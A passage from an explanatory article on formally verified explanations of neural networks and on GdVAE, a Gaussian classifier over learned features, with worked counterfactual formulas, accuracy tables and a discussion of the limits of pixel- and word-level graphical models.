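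A narrower question can need far fewer checks. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, argue that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 kph sign is much more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. Their program ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards "60 kph". It then uses a binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can vary before the verifier can no longer rule out that label, which takes about 10 checks for 1,024 pixels. The proof does not show whether the same changes could make the network mistake the stop sign for some third sign.

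### Where the objection holds

Liao and colleagues' objection to post-hoc explanations does not hold for these proofs. An auditor who has the weights of a moderately sized network can prove that certain pixels determine its prediction within a stated distance, even if the explanation was found after training. The objection does hold for LIME's coefficients if a reader takes them as facts about the network. As with tree ensembles, it also holds when a company keeps its model secret. Outsiders who can run the network can refute a sufficient reason by finding one counterexample, but they cannot prove it by sampling.

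Explanations of the largest models can be proved only in principle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks in which the biggest network has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values. The organisers allowed six hours for 18 questions about this network, an average of 20 minutes each. At that rate, testing every input value separately for one explanation would take more than five years.

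Transformers, the design behind current language models, are harder still. The competition's image transformers have about 70,000 parameters, and their designers kept them shallow and narrow. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a text model the size of GPT-2, but replaces some of its parts with short programs and verifies one small mechanism, which closes quotation marks. The proof covers only 1,280 listed prompts.

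A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier. The tool that came second in the 2026 competition is "vibe-coded". Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but to accept a claim that none exists, they must trust the verifier's code or repeat the proof with another tool. Many verifiers' proofs hold for exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds numbers, so a case very close to the boundary can get a different label in practice.

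### A Gaussian classifier on learned features

Some designers build the explanation into the network instead. Neural additive models, for example, add up the outputs of separate networks, each of which takes a single feature or a small group of them. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) looks for provable explanations of these models. If every term depends on only one feature, the largest possible losses add up, as in naive Bayes. Terms for groups of features can overlap, which makes sorting the losses unreliable.

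*The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, by Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), describes an image network with a Gaussian classifier inside it. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, such as 10 for a digit or 64 for a face, and a decoder turns the list back into an image. For each class, the model learns a mean and a variance for every number in the list, and it applies Bayes' rule to choose the class. The numbers are independent within each class, so the classifier is Gaussian naive Bayes with features from a neural network. The class means serve as prototypes, which the decoder can turn into images.

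For explanations, the model gives every class the same variances, which makes the log-odds linear:

f(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the list of learned features. Each weight in w is the difference between the two class means for that feature, divided by its variance. To reach log-odds of δ, the nearest counterfactual is

z′ = z + κv, where κ = [δ − f(z)] / (w·v)

For ordinary distance, the direction v is w. For the whitened distance, it is the difference between the two prototypes.

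Suppose a classifier uses two learned features with variances 1 and 0.25, and its two equally common classes have prototypes (0, 0) and (2, 1). The weights are then 2 and 4, and the log-odds of the second class are 2·z1 + 4·z2 − 4. An image at (0, 0) has log-odds of −4. The nearest point with log-odds of zero is (0.4, 0.8) by ordinary distance and (1, 0.5), halfway between the prototypes, by whitened distance. A 95% probability of the second class requires log-odds of 2.94, which moves the whitened counterfactual to (1.74, 0.87). A reader can check these results by hand, whereas finding counterfactuals with Liao and colleagues' quadratic log-odds requires a solver.

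The transparent part costs little accuracy on two of the three data sets that Haselhoff and colleagues used for this comparison:

| Task | GdVAE | Black-box classifier with the same kind of encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ten handwritten digits | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Ten kinds of everyday object | 65.1% | 69.0% |
| Gender of a face | 96.7% | 96.7% |

All the networks were deliberately small, so these results don't show how GdVAE would compare with the best image classifiers.

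### An exact formula and an inexact picture

The formula reaches the requested log-odds exactly, but only in the learned features. The decoder has to turn those features into an image, and encoding that image again may give different features. Haselhoff and colleagues measured the resulting error by requesting counterfactual faces with probabilities of smiling from 5% to 95%, then classifying the generated images. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the mean squared difference between the requested probabilities and the classifier's probabilities for the images. C3LT and EBPE are post-hoc methods that the researchers adapted for the comparison.

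| Method | Correlation between requested and actual probability | Typical error (percentage points) | Realism score (lower is better) | Change to the image (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GdVAE, whitened distance | 0.82 | 19 | 86 | 0.92 |
| GdVAE, towards the other prototype | 0.89 | 14 | 129 | 5.81 |
| C3LT | 0.90 | 20 | 101 | 3.97 |
| EBPE | 0.94 | 11 | 192 | 1.54 |

A user who asks GdVAE for a face with a 70% probability of smiling could easily get one that the same model rates at 50% or 90%. EBPE, which trains a separate image generator, came closer to the requested probabilities, but GdVAE changed the images less and produced more realistic ones. Haselhoff notes in the paper's supplement that EBPE trained for only 24 rounds in this comparison, compared with 300 originally, so it might have done better with more training. For images of the digits 0 and 1, GdVAE's typical error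 was only 9 percentage points.

The supplement also proves that no counterfactual is closer than the one on the straight line, but the proof is about distance between learned features. The result holds for distance between images only if the encoder's features follow the class distributions closely. If they don't, a curved path may lead to an image that looks more like the original.

The bigger gap is in what the features mean. A feature in a medical Bayesian network might be blood pressure, which a doctor can measure independently, whereas a feature in GdVAE might be the 17th number in a list. An auditor can confirm that this number rose by 0.8 and added 1.2 to the log-odds, but can't tell from the equations whether it represents the mouth, the lighting or a mixture of both. Decoding several values of the feature would show how the image changes, but it wouldn't prove that the encoder responds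 only to the part of the face that changes. Haselhoff also acknowledges that the method changes all the class-related attributes together, without fine control over individual ones.

The prototypes can still prompt useful questions. Those for smiling and not smiling both looked female, which led the researchers to compare accuracy by gender. Accuracy was 91.1% for women and 89.9% for men. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs for men, so it is weak evidence of worse performance on men.

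### Graphs over pixels and words

A conditional Gaussian classifier could in principle use pixels as its features. A TAN for colour photographs of faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would have more than three million arrows, but the main problem is that a reader could verify every term in the log-odds without learning anything about faces. If someone moves the camera slightly, the same face falls on different pixels, so the variable "brightness at row 400, column 310" describes an eye in one photograph and a cheek in the next. An arrow between neighbouring pixels would mostly reflect that they tend to have similar colours.

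Text is a partial exception because individual words have meanings. A naive Bayes spam filter can use the presence of each word as a feature, and its weights are easy to read. But it treats "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as the same message. Using a variable for each position in the text would keep the word order, but the fifth word of one message has no particular relation to the fifth word of another, so those variables have the same weakness as pixels.

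Someone has to turn the raw input into named variables before a graph can be used sensibly. For a photograph of a rash, a neural network could detect findings that dermatologists already name, such as plaques, pustules and ulcers, and a Bayesian network could relate them to diseases. A doctor could then compare the findings with the patient's skin and use the graph to check how they were related to diseases.

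The plaque detector in the first step would still be a neural network. Wu and colleagues warn of a diagnosis model whose explanation mentions only lesions, even though it gives different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions but different skin tones. The same could happen here if the detector missed more plaques on dark skin. The graph's explanations would all describe the graph accurately, but none would mention skin tone.
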